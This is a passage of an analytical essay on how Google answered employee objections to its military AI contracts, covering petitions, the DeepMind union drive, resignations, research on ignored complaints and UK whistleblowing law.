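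Google's public reply also failed to address the allegations about violence and surveillance. The company told TIME that it complied with its AI Principles and that Project Nimbus, its Israeli contract, was not directed at sensitive military work. Google had given that assurance before, and the signatories had already objected in their letter that it did not deny the allegations.

### Turner's emails and proposal

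Turner wrote to Google executives in 2026 and gives the dates in a longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The first complaint was about Google's sales to US immigration authorities, and came after federal officers killed two people in January. In February, at Dean's suggestion, Turner emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. The email urged Google, on human rights and reputational grounds, to stop working with those agencies. None of the three replied. This is the weakest of Turner's examples, because the email cited no AI principle and chief executives can't answer every employee who writes to them about public affairs.

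Google's handling of Turner's 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body is harder to defend. Turner sent it to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither replied at first. After a reminder, one referred Turner to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Turner went back to the senior pair, pointed out that the Pentagon wanted all its AI contractors on any-lawful-use terms by 8 July, and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again. Neither answered, and Google signed on 27 April. By Turner's account, senior managers had said throughout March not to worry, because Google's leaders would never sign such a deal.

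The only source for this account is Turner, who paraphrases private conversations, warns that readers cannot verify them, and accepts that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. The reported contract contains none of the proposal's binding terms, but that would also be true if the policy staff had read the proposal and rejected it. Google did not respond when Nolan asked for comment on the deal and the staff's objections.

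The day after Google signed, staff did receive a memo from Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs. Walker wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He called AI unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance, and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He also pointed out that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems.

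These are arguments for working with the military, which was only part of what staff disputed. Many wanted to know whether Google would supply its models without binding limits. Walker's only response to this was that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

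### Liguori's refused discussion

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Project Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. A senior manager refused, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Liguori then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", saying they broke a policy against "aggressive language".

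The news site openDemocracy has seen the letter to her colleagues, but Liguori is the source for the refusal and the deletions. Both may also have innocent explanations. A manager can reasonably keep a team meeting about electricity to its subject, and many employers restrict inflammatory language at work. The refusal and deletions would matter more if Google gave her no other place to raise the issue, or if it left up equally heated posts on other subjects. Google may already have heard much the same complaint from experts. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori says that Google had received warnings about Nimbus from its own staff and from an outside consultancy, which advised it not to supply AI tools.

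Another DeepMind engineer is suing Google over what Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) calls an unlawful dismissal. The engineer had used internal forums, email and flyers to question Google's work for Israel. A Google spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that the company would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively within its policies.

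A company can also make discussion harder by closing the channels where staff talk. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 revolt.

### What staff learn from silence

When a complaint goes unanswered, staff have reason to doubt that the company's complaints channel works. Suppose an employee thinks the channel is as likely to work as not, and that a working channel answers 80% of complaints within a month while a broken one answers 20%. After a month of silence, the employee should put the chance that the channel works at 20%. After a second ignored complaint, that chance falls to about 6%. Colleagues who hear what happened can draw the same conclusion without ever complaining.

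The numbers are invented, but they show why it helps to warn people about delays. If even a working channel answers only 40% of such complaints in the first month, a month of silence lowers the employee's estimate that the channel works only slightly, from 50% to 43%. A short message saying when to expect a decision can prevent a lot of mistrust if the company keeps to that date.

An employee who no longer expects an answer can give up, organise with others, leave or take the complaint outside the company. The classic account of this choice is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Voice takes effort, so people are more willing to use it when they think it might succeed. Loyal people wait longer before leaving, which gives voice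 more time to work.

Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about an organisation's quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. Management then hears fewer complaints even though nothing has improved. AI researchers can usually find other jobs, so if complaints stop at a laboratory, its staff may have accepted the deal or the objectors may have left.

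Turner's behaviour fits the theory well. Turner spent almost three months on internal appeals, avoided journalists throughout, and published only after leaving. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Others stayed and made more modest demands. The Financial Times reported that opponents of the deal were regrouping to push for transparency and better oversight.

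But neither resignation shows that silence by itself drives people out. Turner would probably have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed, and Liguori objected to the contracts themselves, which would have remained in place even if the company had refused promptly and courteously. Fortune (2026) reported in August that current and former DeepMind employees also cited delayed models and high-profile departures as grievances, alongside the fight over defence contracts.

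### Studies of ignored complaints and lost trust

Much of the direct evidence on ignored reports comes from people who sought help. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), by the British charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, analysed 1,000 cases from the charity's advice line. Whistleblowers reported no response from management, good or bad, in 60% of the cases, and 74% said nothing had happened about the wrongdoing. People whose employers respond well have little reason to call an advice line, so these figures surely overstate how often employers in general ignore reports.

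Advice-line records are more useful for tracing what people do next. In *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) studied 868 such cases in Britain. People generally raised their concern at least twice inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all. Each time, they tended to look for someone more independent to tell. So a company that ignores the first complaint will usually get another chance to answer, though the person complaining may trust it less by then.

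Researchers have studied that loss of trust through the "psychological contract", meaning what employees believe their employer has promised them beyond the written terms. For someone who joined DeepMind because of its stance on weapons, that stance was part of the contract. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) combined 51 studies. Perceived breach correlated at 0.65 with mistrust of the employer and 0.42 with the intention to leave, but only at about 0.06 with actually leaving, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

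If unanswered complaints have similar effects, a company that ignores them will keep most of its staff but lose much of their goodwill. Liguori told Ette Media that she lost the motivation to do her day-to-day job months before she resigned. However, the correlations don't prove that broken promises cause mistrust. Many such studies ask the same people about both, and an employee who already distrusts the company is likely to see more broken promises.

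Psychologists use the term "institutional betrayal" when an institution fails to prevent harm to people who depend on it, or responds badly afterwards. In *Dangerous Safe Havens* (2013), Smith and Freyd surveyed 345 female college students, of whom 233 reported an unwanted sexual experience. Nearly half of them also reported institutional betrayal, such as the institution making it difficult to report the experience. These women had more anxiety, dissociation and other symptoms, and the statistical models explained 10% to 17% of the variation in symptoms.

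Those effect sizes can't be carried over to a contract dispute, because the students had suffered severe personal harm, while Turner and Liguori were objecting mainly to harm done to other people. A single survey also can't establish cause. But the study makes it plausible that an institution's response causes harm beyond that of the original event.

The best data suggest that companies that welcome complaints do not end up with more lawsuits, though managers may worry that they will. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using records from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

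*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a post by the two researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of a reporting system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The researchers found no evidence that companies with active systems faced more reports to regulators.

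These are associations, and good management could explain them, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The data also show little about complaints over principles. Stubben and Welch could see how often managers opened a report, how long the review took and how it ended, but not what the employee had written. Of the reports, 54.9% concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 15.7% concerned business integrity, which covers bribery, conflicts of interest and false records. An objection to a lawful contract is unlike most of these, and the company may not regard it as a report of wrongdoing.

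More recent figures show that a company can uphold an employee's report and still take no action. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received by 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation upheld 44% of its reports. At organisations based in the Asia-Pacific region, 24.5% of upheld reports led to no action.

### Does silence destroy accountability?

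Holding a company to account means being able to demand an explanation, judge it and impose some consequence. If the company does not answer, the employee has no reasons to rebut and no finding to appeal. The problem is worst for voluntary commitments, because usually no official can demand the answer instead.

A company that doesn't answer its staff may still be acting. Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest, apparently because of an ethics review, so an employee who had complained and heard nothing would have been wrong to conclude that nobody there cared. Employees who get no answer can also take their complaints public. Turner's and Liguori's public accounts brought Google more scrutiny than two private refusals would have, but too late to affect the signing.

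The more certain harm from silence is lost time. If the policy staff had rejected Turner's proposal on 10 April, Turner would have had 17 days to seek support elsewhere before Google signed. An employee who is still waiting for an answer has a reason not to escalate. A company that wants to sign a deal therefore benefits from leaving objections unanswered, whether or not anyone intends the delay. Silence also avoids the risks of a written refusal, which staff can quote, leak or use in court.

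### Lawful reasons to say little

Companies sometimes have good reasons for withholding information, such as secrecy rules that may prevent them from describing what a military customer does with a model. But a company can usually explain how it interprets its own published principles without revealing an operation, and OpenAI even published extracts of its classified agreement.

A company also has reason to be discreet while it negotiates, because if it tells thousands of employees which terms it would accept, the customer will soon find out. Google had particular cause for caution. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials already doubted Google's reliability because it had dropped Project Maven and its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. This reason for discretion mostly disappears once both sides have signed.

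Legal privilege protects confidential advice that lawyers give a company, but the company may lose that protection if it circulates the advice widely. Without sharing the advice, it can still tell an employee that it considered the complaint and found no breach.

Studies of how employers deliver bad news suggest that a reasoned refusal would often preserve more trust than silence. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) compared factories during a temporary 15% pay cut. Theft rose where the employer cut pay, but less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and sensitively. The study covered only a few factories, so other differences between them may have contributed. *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) pooled 54 samples and found that explanations improved people's sense of fairness and their reactions to a decision.

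In those samples, excuses, which attribute a decision to circumstances, worked better than justifications, which defend it as right. Walker's memo was a justification. If Google signed partly because it feared being treated as Anthropic had been, that excuse might have persuaded more of its staff, but the company could hardly put it in writing while selling to the Pentagon.

People with a moral objection are probably harder to win over than people with a smaller pay packet. A clear refusal might have made Turner leave sooner, but it could still have preserved trust in management's honesty, which vague reassurance puts at risk. Google deleted its bans eight months after Ibrahim's assurance about weapons and surveillance, and it signed the Pentagon deal the month after managers told Turner that it wouldn't. Ibrahim and the managers may have been sincere, but telling Turner that Google hadn't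 decided and might sign would have been more accurate, though less comforting.

### The minimum adequate answer

An adequate answer can be short, and it can reject the complaint. The company should say which principle it applied, in which version, and whether the deal complies with it. It should give at least one reason specific enough for the employee to dispute. It should also name the person who decided, disclose whether that person approved the deal, and tell the employee who can review the decision. If the company is withholding something, it should give the reason, such as classification or a live negotiation, and say when it expects to say more. If it hasn't decided yet, it should give a date for its decision, and if the complaint arrived before the deal was signed, that date should fall before signing.

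A few sentences would have been enough to answer Turner's proposal. The policy staff could have written on 10 April that they had read it and would not recommend it, because they expected the Pentagon to reject any contract with outside audits. They could have added that the 2025 principles require weighing benefits and risks, that a named executive would do this before the company signed anything, and that Turner could send objections to that executive by 20 April. Turner would have disagreed with nearly all of this, but would have known what to contest and the deadline for doing so.

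The 2024 letter called for an answer to each of its three requests. Google could have refused to cut off military customers, explaining that its principles, even then, did not forbid selling to militaries. It could have answered the request to investigate by saying whether it could find out how those customers used its technology. If privacy commitments prevented that, the signatories would have learned that nobody was checking whether customers followed the terms of service Ibrahim had cited.

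A company can't reply like this to every message, but it could limit the duty to complaints that identify a published promise and a particular deal or product. It could also answer identical complaints with a single reply that all staff can read. The 2024 letter would qualify if the company accepted military cloud contracts as a specific enough group. Turner's email about immigration enforcement cited no promise, so it would not qualify. Liguori's request for a team discussion wouldn't either, but the manager who turned it down could have told her where to send a complaint that would.

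## Petitions, unions and resignations

Employees whose complaints go unanswered can act together to pressure the company. They can make a deal more trouble than it is worth without having to prove that it breaks a principle. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, quotes a DeepMind researcher who said that staff leverage had never been "very direct" and had always worked by pointing out a problem and making it harder to carry on.

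Much of the harm staff protests can do to a company comes from losing talented people. Competition for the best AI researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Losing one such researcher can therefore cost a company more than a small contract earns. Bad publicity hurts most when customers can easily leave, as some ChatGPT users did over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Protests can also make the customer in a contract doubt that the supplier will stay, and a military that plans years ahead may then choose another supplier.

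### Project Maven and the Gemini deal

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work, and Google signed its Pentagon deal within days.

The 2026 letter had fewer signatures, but The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* reports that the first 580 or so signatories included 20 directors and vice presidents. More than 100 DeepMind employees separately demanded that nobody use the laboratory's research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting.

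The staff's request in 2018 was also easier for Google to grant, because the company could end its part in Maven by finishing the work and letting the contract expire. In 2026 staff wanted Google to turn down a powerful customer during a negotiation, and they learned how close the deal was only from a leak. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

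The Next Web attributes the difference largely to money. Google gave up only a few million dollars of revenue when it dropped Maven, whereas the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions. But the market figure covers every supplier, and Google was evidently willing to forgo a large sum in 2018, when it also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of its new AI principles.

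Rival suppliers had also signed deals by 2026, so Google could say that it was following an industry standard. The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2018 too, and it continued Maven without Google. But the rivals' deals changed how much protest could hurt Google. OpenAI had already taken the worst of the public anger, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan thought Google was hoping that people had moved on. An employee who quit over the deal would also find the same any-lawful-use standard at most of the large AI companies. Anthropic was the exception, and losing researchers to a direct competitor would hurt Google more than losing them to a university.

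Political pressure is a better explanation. Google risked little by leaving Maven, but Anthropic's refusal in 2026 led to a federal ban and a designation as a supply chain risk. The government's antitrust cases also made Google vulnerable, as Turner warned colleagues in a March memo. Pressure can explain why Google did not refuse the Pentagon, but not why it accepted "should not" when OpenAI, facing the same administration, obtained the firmer "shall not".

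The job market probably matters less than it seems. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' influence. But fear for their jobs did not stop Google workers from signing a demand for protection against layoffs in July 2026. More than 4,500 signed it, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. The Pentagon letter may have drawn fewer names because fewer people knew about it, they had less time, or fewer of them objected.

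Earlier dismissals may have had a narrower effect. The Next Web concludes that Google removes employees who object publicly, citing Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team until 2020 and 2021 respectively, and 28 employees Google fired in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus. (Google maintains that Gebru resigned.) That conclusion is too strong, since Turner attacked the Pentagon deal on X in April and stayed until June. The 2024 dismissals followed sit-ins at Google's offices, so they probably deter employees from disruptive protest more than from signing petitions, although disruption raises costs fastest.

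Google's leaders may simply have wanted the work more than they had in 2018, a possibility these explanations leave out. They deleted the ban on weapons in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and told staff in 2026 that they were proud to work with defence departments. A petition is more likely to succeed when management is already undecided. Google's change of view and the fear of punishment together seem to explain most of the difference.

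### Leverage held by a few senior staff

Turner did not expect a mass petition to work. Google had ignored a large one about immigration enforcement, and Turner thought the company wouldn't much care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. Turner planned to persuade a few people whom Google could hardly replace, and ultimately only Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-lead of the Gemini project.

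The reasoning was that if a larger group of senior staff threatened to resign together, the chief executive could split the group by offering some of them retention bonuses. Once a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed, and each would doubt that leaving alone would achieve anything. Turner did collect about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, but to show support for him, not to threaten the company.

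On 9 March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had organised it for AI professionals acting in a personal capacity. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, eight of them through Turner. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not. The brief Dean signed added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. A former official told the New York Times that some in the administration feared Google might agree to broad use and then back out again.

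Turner regards that hesitation as a partial success. It may also have had a drawback, because a customer that expects a supplier to back out has a reason to insist on terms that make backing out difficult, such as the clauses on vetoes and filters in Google's deal. No public evidence shows that officials asked for those terms because of the brief, and they already wanted broad rights from every supplier.

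It is not publicly known whether Dean threatened to resign over the deal. Turner infers that he did not, because such a threat should have won at least one binding restriction. This is plausible, but Pichai might have received a threat and decided that losing Dean would do less harm than angering the government. Dean left in August, more than three months after Google signed, which was too late to change the deal's terms. No public evidence shows that he left because of the deal.

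### The union drive at DeepMind

In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's UK offices voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the union. Only union members voted, and people who have joined a union usually want it recognised, but some reports presented this as a vote by DeepMind's workforce. The company told Nolan that no vote to unionise had taken place.

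On 5 May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as joint representatives of about 1,000 staff. The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped a union could win staff a place in ethics reviews, or even on Alphabet's board.

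Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.

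The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Wired, quotes the CWU's John Chadfield as saying that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened to both staff who wanted a union and those who didn't. Google has meanwhile let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices under a new legal right of access (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

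By 1 December staff were expecting a ballot. Steinhorn (2026) says in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover about 1,200 people. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide to applications made since 30 October, sets out the rules. The committee can accept an application only if at least 10% of the workers concerned belong to the unions. If it then holds a ballot, the unions need a majority of those who vote, so 201 votes would be enough if 400 of the 1,200 people voted. The organisers hope for a turnout above half, which would make the result harder to dismiss. Unions that lose a ballot cannot apply again for three years.

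### What Google would have to bargain over

Even if the unions win recognition, the law will not oblige Google to discuss its customers with them. Under the statutory procedure, an employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and consult the union about training. Steinhorn says management has made this point to staff, and it is correct. The unions' own *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks workers to support bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, and does not mention weapons or ethics.

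Courts can read the three subjects broadly. Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) records that the airline Jet2 accepted only a limited duty to negotiate with its pilots' union about rosters, and that the Court of Appeal ruled for the union. But a roster, unlike a contract with the Pentagon, is close to the ordinary meaning of "hours" because it determines when a pilot works.

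| Demand | Must Google bargain over it after statutory recognition? | What a voluntary agreement could do |
|---|---|---|
| End US and Israeli military use | No | Commit Google to refuse or end certain contracts |
| Restore the 2018 bans | No | Require the unions' consent before Google changes them again |
| Create an independent ethics body | No | Set its membership, powers and access to contracts |
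| Let staff refuse work on moral grounds | Probably not, except for any effect on pay | Add the right to individual employment contracts |

Google and the unions are free to bargain over more than the law requires. Of the staff's demands, the right to refuse best suits a union agreement, because it concerns what employees have to do. The right could also become enforceable. British collective agreements don't normally bind the employer and union in law, but their terms can become part of each worker's contract. If Google then punished an engineer for refusing a military project, the engineer could bring a claim, which nobody can do today based on Google's AI Principles.

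Without such an agreement, the union's influence would depend on the threat of disruption. The CWU has said its campaign includes "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Liguori told Steinhorn that companies can't risk strikes by the people who maintain these systems, though she said no strike was close. British law generally protects strikers only in disputes about employment matters. A strike solely over the Pentagon contract would therefore be legally risky, while one for the right to refuse work would be easier to defend.

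### Which resignations concerned deals

Several AI researchers resigned publicly in 2026, but not all for the same reason.

| Person | Position | Departure | Stated reason | About a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | June | The Pentagon contract | Yes |
| René Mayrhofer | Director for Android platform security, Google | Gave notice in June | The Pentagon contract | Yes |
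| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, Google | August | No public link to the Pentagon contract | Not known |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | By September | The company's safety practices | No |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | October | US and Israeli military contracts | Yes |

The headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, comes from Mayrhofer's complaint. Turner, writing that summer, knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. Google can replace three people, so their departures probably mattered more for the attention they attracted than for the loss of their work.

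Biddle contrasts Liguori, who objected to what Google was already selling, with a wave of researchers who left AI companies that autumn because they feared AI might turn against humanity. In her resignation letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that the kind of general-purpose AI they were racing to build would do more harm than good in present conditions. Her objection went beyond two contracts, so better contract terms would probably not have kept her.

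Coxon's case shows how a resignation can encourage people who stay. After he publicly criticised Anthropic's safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns, Curi reports. But a company can respond to a complaint about safety practices by changing its own procedures, whereas Google would have had to give up customers to satisfy Liguori.

### How OpenAI's staff changed its president's plans

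By the end of September 2026 OpenAI's staff had won a clear success, though not over a deal. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had reportedly withdrawn his support from Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. He and his wife had promised it $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Some OpenAI researchers had criticised the group openly.

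*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published by Semafor, is a detailed account that draws on internal Slack messages. It begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a company blog post on AI policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, eventually told staff that he had no plans to make the second $25 million donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the matter "so much of a distraction".

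Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was healthy but that the pace of its technological progress ultimately drove the company's policy. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi interprets the firings as a limit on dissent, although OpenAI cited a breach of trust.

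Backing down saved Brockman $25 million, and he broke no contract and had no reason to fear government retaliation. OpenAI's amendment of its Pentagon deal in March is better evidence of how pressure can affect a military contract. At least one senior employee resigned over the deal, and Altman apologised, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI kept the contract but tightened its surveillance terms.

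The difference in what staff asked for may have mattered. A company can improve a clause without losing its customer, but Google's letter called on Pichai to refuse all classified work. Turner signed it despite thinking it set the wrong limit.

### The objection to a staff veto

Employees who sign petitions are unelected and self-selected. A government negotiating with a chief executive needs to know that the agreement will hold. Curi reports that officials in Washington are frustrated with companies that oppose a rule and later support it, and one source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The most influential researchers have that influence because they are hard to replace, which does not make them good judges of military policy.

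Staff can also use their leverage against safeguards. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Staff pressure helped defeat a board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' profits.

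Google's staff did not have a veto, however. Management heard their objections and signed the deal anyway. Employees who refuse to work on a project withhold only their own labour, so the company can assign other people, and the customer can go to another supplier. Staff have a stronger case when they ask a company to keep a promise it has published, because they are holding management to its own decision. Google's staff could make that argument in 2018 once the AI principles existed, and again in the 2024 letter. By 2026 they were asking Google to restore a promise it had withdrawn.

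A union ballot would partly solve self-selection, since everyone in the group the union wants to represent could vote, including people who would never sign a letter. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management at first argued that unions were undemocratic, which is a hard argument to make against a vote of the whole group. But the result would not measure opposition to military work, because some staff may vote for a union to get better pay.

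Another objection, from Hirschman, is that exit leaves an organisation with fewer critics. The people who replace Turner and Liguori will probably be more comfortable with military contracts, or at least will have joined knowing about them. Turner replies that staying had achieved very little, because the Pentagon deal contained no binding concession even though several senior people at Google had pledged not to support autonomous weapons. That is a good reason to expect little from staying, but it doesn't show that leaving achieves more.

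A right to refuse would let employees keep their jobs without doing work they object to. By itself, it would protect their consciences more than it would restrain the company, because managers could reassign the work. It would affect a deal only if Google could not replace the people who refused.

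## When the law protects staff who report a breach

A company that dismisses an employee for saying that a deal breaches its principles may be acting lawfully. Whistleblowing laws cover protected disclosures, which are reports that meet conditions on their subject, their recipient and what the reporter believes. The report must be about a wrong listed in the statute, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or a fraud on investors. None of the main statutes lists a company's breach of its own principles, so the employee has to show that the same facts point to one of the listed wrongs.

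### Recasting the complaint

Suppose an engineer learns that a military customer will use the company's model to rank targets, although the company's principles rule out weapons. The engineer could allege illegality, for example that the customer is likely to use the rankings in strikes that break the laws of war. The engineer would need evidence of how the customer will behave, and if the contract permits only lawful uses, the company could easily point to that term in reply.

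The engineer could instead report a danger. People who build models often have good evidence of danger, such as test results showing how often a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

An allegation of deception requires less inside knowledge, because the engineer can compare the public promise with the contract. But the promise has to be definite and still in force. Google's staff could have made a reasonable case of deception about a weapons contract in 2024. Such a case would have been much weaker after Google deleted its bans in February 2025.

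Recasting a complaint also changes what it is about. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build targeting software, however accurate, ends up writing about error rates, and the company can respond by reducing them.

| Law | Reports or actions it protects | Does it cover a report that a military deal breaks the company's principles? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act | Reports of crimes, legal breaches, dangers and a few other wrongs | Only if the worker reasonably believes the facts also show a listed wrong |
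| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields | Rarely, because most defence and security matters fall outside it |
| US securities law | Reports of fraud on investors or breaches of securities rules | Only if the company misled investors about its principles |
| US defence contractor law | Reports of illegality, danger or serious mismanagement connected with a Pentagon contract | Only if the facts also show one of these |
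| California's SB 53 | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, by certain safety staff | Very rarely |
| US labour law | Joint action over working conditions | Only the part that concerns the staff's own work |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Reports of AI-related illegality or serious danger | Only if the facts also show one of these |

### Britain's list of wrongs

British law matters most to Google DeepMind's staff in London. To be protected under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed wrong. The list covers crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, and deliberate concealment of any of these. It has also included sexual harassment since April 2026, according to a guide by the law firm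 Lewis Silkin (2026).

Lewis Silkin explains that a disclosure can qualify even if its facts are wrong or the legal obligation does not exist, provided the worker had objective grounds for the belief and not just a rumour. Future wrongdoing must be more probable than not. This test is hard to meet for an any-lawful-use contract, because an employee who can't see what officers do with a model can seldom say that unlawful use is probable and not merely possible.

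A legal obligation can come from a contract, so whether a contract says "shall not" or "should not" also affects who can safely report a misuse. If an OpenAI employee in London learned that the Pentagon was deliberately using the company's models for domestic surveillance, the employee could report a breach of OpenAI's agreement. Google's contract only discourages that use, so a Google employee with the same information would have to argue that the surveillance broke American law. That argument is possible because the Act covers failures under any country's law.

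Google's 2014 acquisition of DeepMind reportedly included a term barring military use of DeepMind's technology. A worker who reasonably believed that this term still bound Google could also report a breach of it. But a worker who had never seen the agreement would have trouble showing that the belief was reasonable.

Danger may be the most promising item on the list. It covers danger to "any individual" in any country, even if nobody has broken the law. Read literally, it would protect an engineer who reported that officers were likely to use a model in targeting, since targeting endangers the people targeted. Tribunals do not appear to have ruled on this reading for military sales. They might well resist it, because it would make any description of an arms maker's ordinary business a protected disclosure. An engineer would be more likely to be protected for reporting that the model picks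 the wrong targets.

Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. A worker who reports a listed wrong to their employer doesn't have to meet any further conditions. One who reports it to an official regulator must also believe that the allegations are substantially true and fall within that regulator's remit. Britain has no general AI regulator to receive a report about a military sale.

The conditions for going to the press are stricter. The worker must not be seeking personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. The worker must usually have told the employer or a regulator first, unless they reasonably feared retaliation or, where no regulator covers the subject, the destruction of evidence. If the wrong is exceptionally serious, the worker doesn't need to have told either of them first.

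If a worker reports a breach, gets no response from the employer and then goes public, the employer's silence helps the worker's case, because the tribunal has to consider what the employer did about the earlier report. But the tribunal must also consider whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality the employer owed to someone else, such as a military customer. The law firm Lewis Silkin warns that the law rarely protects workers who go directly to the press.

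A worker who made a protected disclosure must still connect it to the bad treatment. HR Grapevine's *Google employee loses tribunal after alleging retaliation for reporting sexual comments* (2026) describes a London case in which the tribunal accepted that a Google employee's complaint about a colleague was protected. She lost because the tribunal found that the alleged retaliation had nothing to do with her complaint.

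A worker who wins receives compensation, with no upper limit if the employer dismissed them for the disclosure. An employee can also apply within seven days of dismissal for an order that continues their salary until the case ends, though few do. The tribunal decides how the employer treated the worker, and it cannot make the company answer the original complaint or withdraw from the deal.

### The DeepMind engineer's claim

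A former Google DeepMind research engineer, who has not given his name publicly, is testing how far this law reaches. He left flyers around the London office accusing Google of supplying military AI for use in a genocide and asking colleagues whether their pay was worth it, according to NDTV's *AI Engineer Says Google Fired Him After Protest Over Israel Deals*, which draws on The Guardian's reporting. He also emailed staff to criticise the removal of Google's bans on weapons and surveillance, encouraged them to join a union, and helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, to restore the bans.

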